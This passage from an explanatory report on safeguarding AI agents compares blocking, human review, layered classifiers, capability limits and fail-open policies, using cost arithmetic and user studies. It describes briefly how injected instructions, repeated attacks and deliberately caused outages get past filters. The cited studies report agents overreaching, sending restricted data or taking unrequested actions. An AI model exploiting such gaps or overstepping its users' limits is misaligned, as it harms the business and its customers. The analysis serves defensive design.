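The chance of harm is the hardest figure to know, and it can change whether blocking or reviewing is cheaper. If one call in 100 were harmful, blocking the $500 refund would cost $0.60 and reviewing it $1.41. At one in 10,000, blocking would cost $0.10 and reviewing $0.02.

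The estimate also assumes that a later review catches harms that the check missed as often as it catches others, although a deceptive email that fools a classifier may well fool a reviewer too. It leaves out Ray's finding that a block can lead to a new attempt. Finally, it uses averages, but a small shop might not survive a single $50,000 loss and would reasonably pay more than the average to avoid one.

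### Fixed rules, layers or fewer abilities

AWS prefers enforcing fixed rules outside the agent to scripting every step or relying mainly on human approval. Scripting every step removes the uncertainty, but also most of the reason for using an agent. AWS accepts that human approval will always have a role in critical operations, but doesn't want it as the main control because people tire of giving it.

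Ray's results support AWS's position on caps, permissions and other exact rules. They don't help with emails that may contain personal data, because even a rule enforced outside the model has to rely on a classifier's estimate of whether an email contains any.

Microsoft's products surround a model with several imperfect checks. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended this approach in Sydney in November, saying that companies should surround some models with "very capable layers" (Neely, 2026, *Treat your AI models as insider risk*).

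A second layer adds more protection when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two checks each miss 10 per cent of harmful calls and wrongly block 2 per cent of harmless ones, and the harness stops a call if either objects. By Ray's bounds, together they miss between 0 and 10 per cent of harmful calls and wrongly block between 2 and 4 per cent of harmless ones. If their errors were independent, they would miss 1 per cent of harmful calls. Two classifiers trained on similar data probably share many of their errors, so adding a spending cap to a classifier is likely to give more protection than adding a second classifier.

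Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, thinks layering defences is the wrong way to stop attacks. In September 2025, *The Economist* compared AI security to Victorian engineering, when builders made everything stronger than necessary because they couldn't trust their iron. Willison (2025) replied that "99% is a failing grade" in application security, because an attacker will look for the 1 per cent that gets through.

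The arithmetic supports him when attackers can keep trying. A filter that stops 99 per cent of attempts has a 63 per cent chance of letting through at least one of 100 independent attempts, and an attacker who finds one that works can use it again. But the same filter removes 99 per cent of the losses from an agent's own mistakes, because nobody is choosing the mistakes to get past it. The disagreement is therefore largely about which threat a company faces. In the cost estimate, the miss rate is fixed for mistakes but rises for attacks as the attackers learn.

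Willison recommends removing one of the three things that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, or a way to send data out. He thinks the last is usually the easiest to remove. The lamp shop's agent needs email, but the shop could let it write only to the address on the order it is handling and open only that customer's records. Planted instructions could still make the agent write something foolish, but they couldn't make it email the customer list to a stranger.

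In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026), Nadella recommends that companies treat models like powerful employees, who may make mistakes or fall under someone else's influence without being malicious. He would have them give each model an identity and limited privileges, keep a record of its actions that nobody can alter, and ensure that an authorised person can stop it mid-task. He also warns against relying on models to watch other models, which can leave a company with "nested black boxes". Like AWS, he wants the decisive controls to be outside the model.

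Nadella also says that the people affected should be told promptly when such systems fail, but Microsoft did not plan to do this for the gap in Copilot's audit log.

AWS and Microsoft both sell the controls they recommend. Following Willison's advice makes the agent less useful but doesn't require a company to buy anything.

Government guidance is less specific about how to combine controls. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced the six agencies' joint guidance on adopting agents. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the US National Security Agency's release lists five areas of risk: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. The list implies that companies need both preventive controls and records, because they can deal with excessive privileges only in advance and accountability requires records. The NCSC's advice to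 limit the impact of prompt injection is closer to Willison's approach than to a search for the perfect filter.

### Asking a person

Human approval is a middle option between blocking calls and letting them all through. A reviewer can use judgement where the rules fall short, and can release a call that a check has wrongly held. But the evidence suggests that people are worse at reviewing calls than companies tend to assume.

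Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of its coding agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But when the agent presents a whole plan, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. Plans may be wrong more often, or people may read more carefully when they have one large decision to make instead of hundreds of small ones.

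Some users stop reading approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that didn't make clear what the command would do.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better prompts help. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file that it has built from the full invoices. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file. Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them on harmful requests, using one of four displays:

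| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact input values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The values, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. Half of all requests in the test were harmful, and reviewers would probably do worse at work, where harmful requests are rare.

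Standing rules may save people from deciding each time, but they may also let more overreach through. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. People who had to approve or reject each action blocked 60 per cent of the seven, while those who set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data blocked 40 per cent.

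The rules did little because 81 per cent of them were "ask me", and users then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Users may have wanted some of these actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, so not every approval was a mistake. But a business shouldn't assume that an "ask" rule protects it as well as a "never" rule.

By the cost estimate, the shop would do better to let an employee overrule the check on refunds but not on customer data. Suppose she can release blocked calls and makes errors at the same rates as the reviewers with the best display. Leaving out her wages, the cost for a $60 refund falls from 11 cents to about 3, because she releases most of the calls blocked by mistake. The cost for the $50,000 leak rises from $5.10 to about $16, because she also releases a quarter of the calls the check blocked correctly.

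Asking people for approval less often should also help. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sequence in which the software first blocks whatever a rule forbids, then allows low-risk actions automatically, and asks a person only about the rest. The paper sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Another way is to confine the agent to a sandbox and stop asking about actions that can't affect anything outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut its coding agent's approval requests by 84 per cent. A sandbox is less useful for refunds and customer emails, which have to reach the customer.

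*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that each request show whether the action can be undone, so people know which requests deserve their attention. It also warns against software that learns from past approvals, since a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure rather than trust.

### When failing open is defensible

The same arithmetic applies when a check doesn't return a result. If the harness fails closed, it blocks every call, and nearly all of those blocks are false, so the cost is about $5 per call on the invented figures. If it fails open and the shop reviews the calls later, the cost is the "review only" figure. That is $0.15 for a $500 refund, so failing open is much cheaper. For the $50,000 leak it is $46, so failing closed is better.

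This holds only if harmful calls are no more common during an outage than at other times. An attacker might wait for an outage or cause one by overloading the check. If one call in ten were harmful, failing open would cost $14 for each $500 refund, and failing closed would cost $4.50.

The harness can often avoid the choice by holding the action. Yan's experimental software prompts the user whenever its classifier fails or gives an uncertain result. Hossain and colleagues' system gives missing evidence a separate verdict so that reviewers don't mistake it for safety, and in their test the system blocked actions with that verdict. A delay usually harms a customer less than a refusal, but after a long outage staff may face hundreds of held requests at once, when they are most likely to approve them without reading.

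The lamp shop can reasonably fail open on €60 refunds, letting them through when the classifier is down, if three conditions hold. The payment system must enforce the daily cap itself, so that the cap still works without the classifier. The log must mark each unchecked refund as "no answer", and someone must review those refunds soon afterwards. An email with a customer's records attached should wait until the check is working again.
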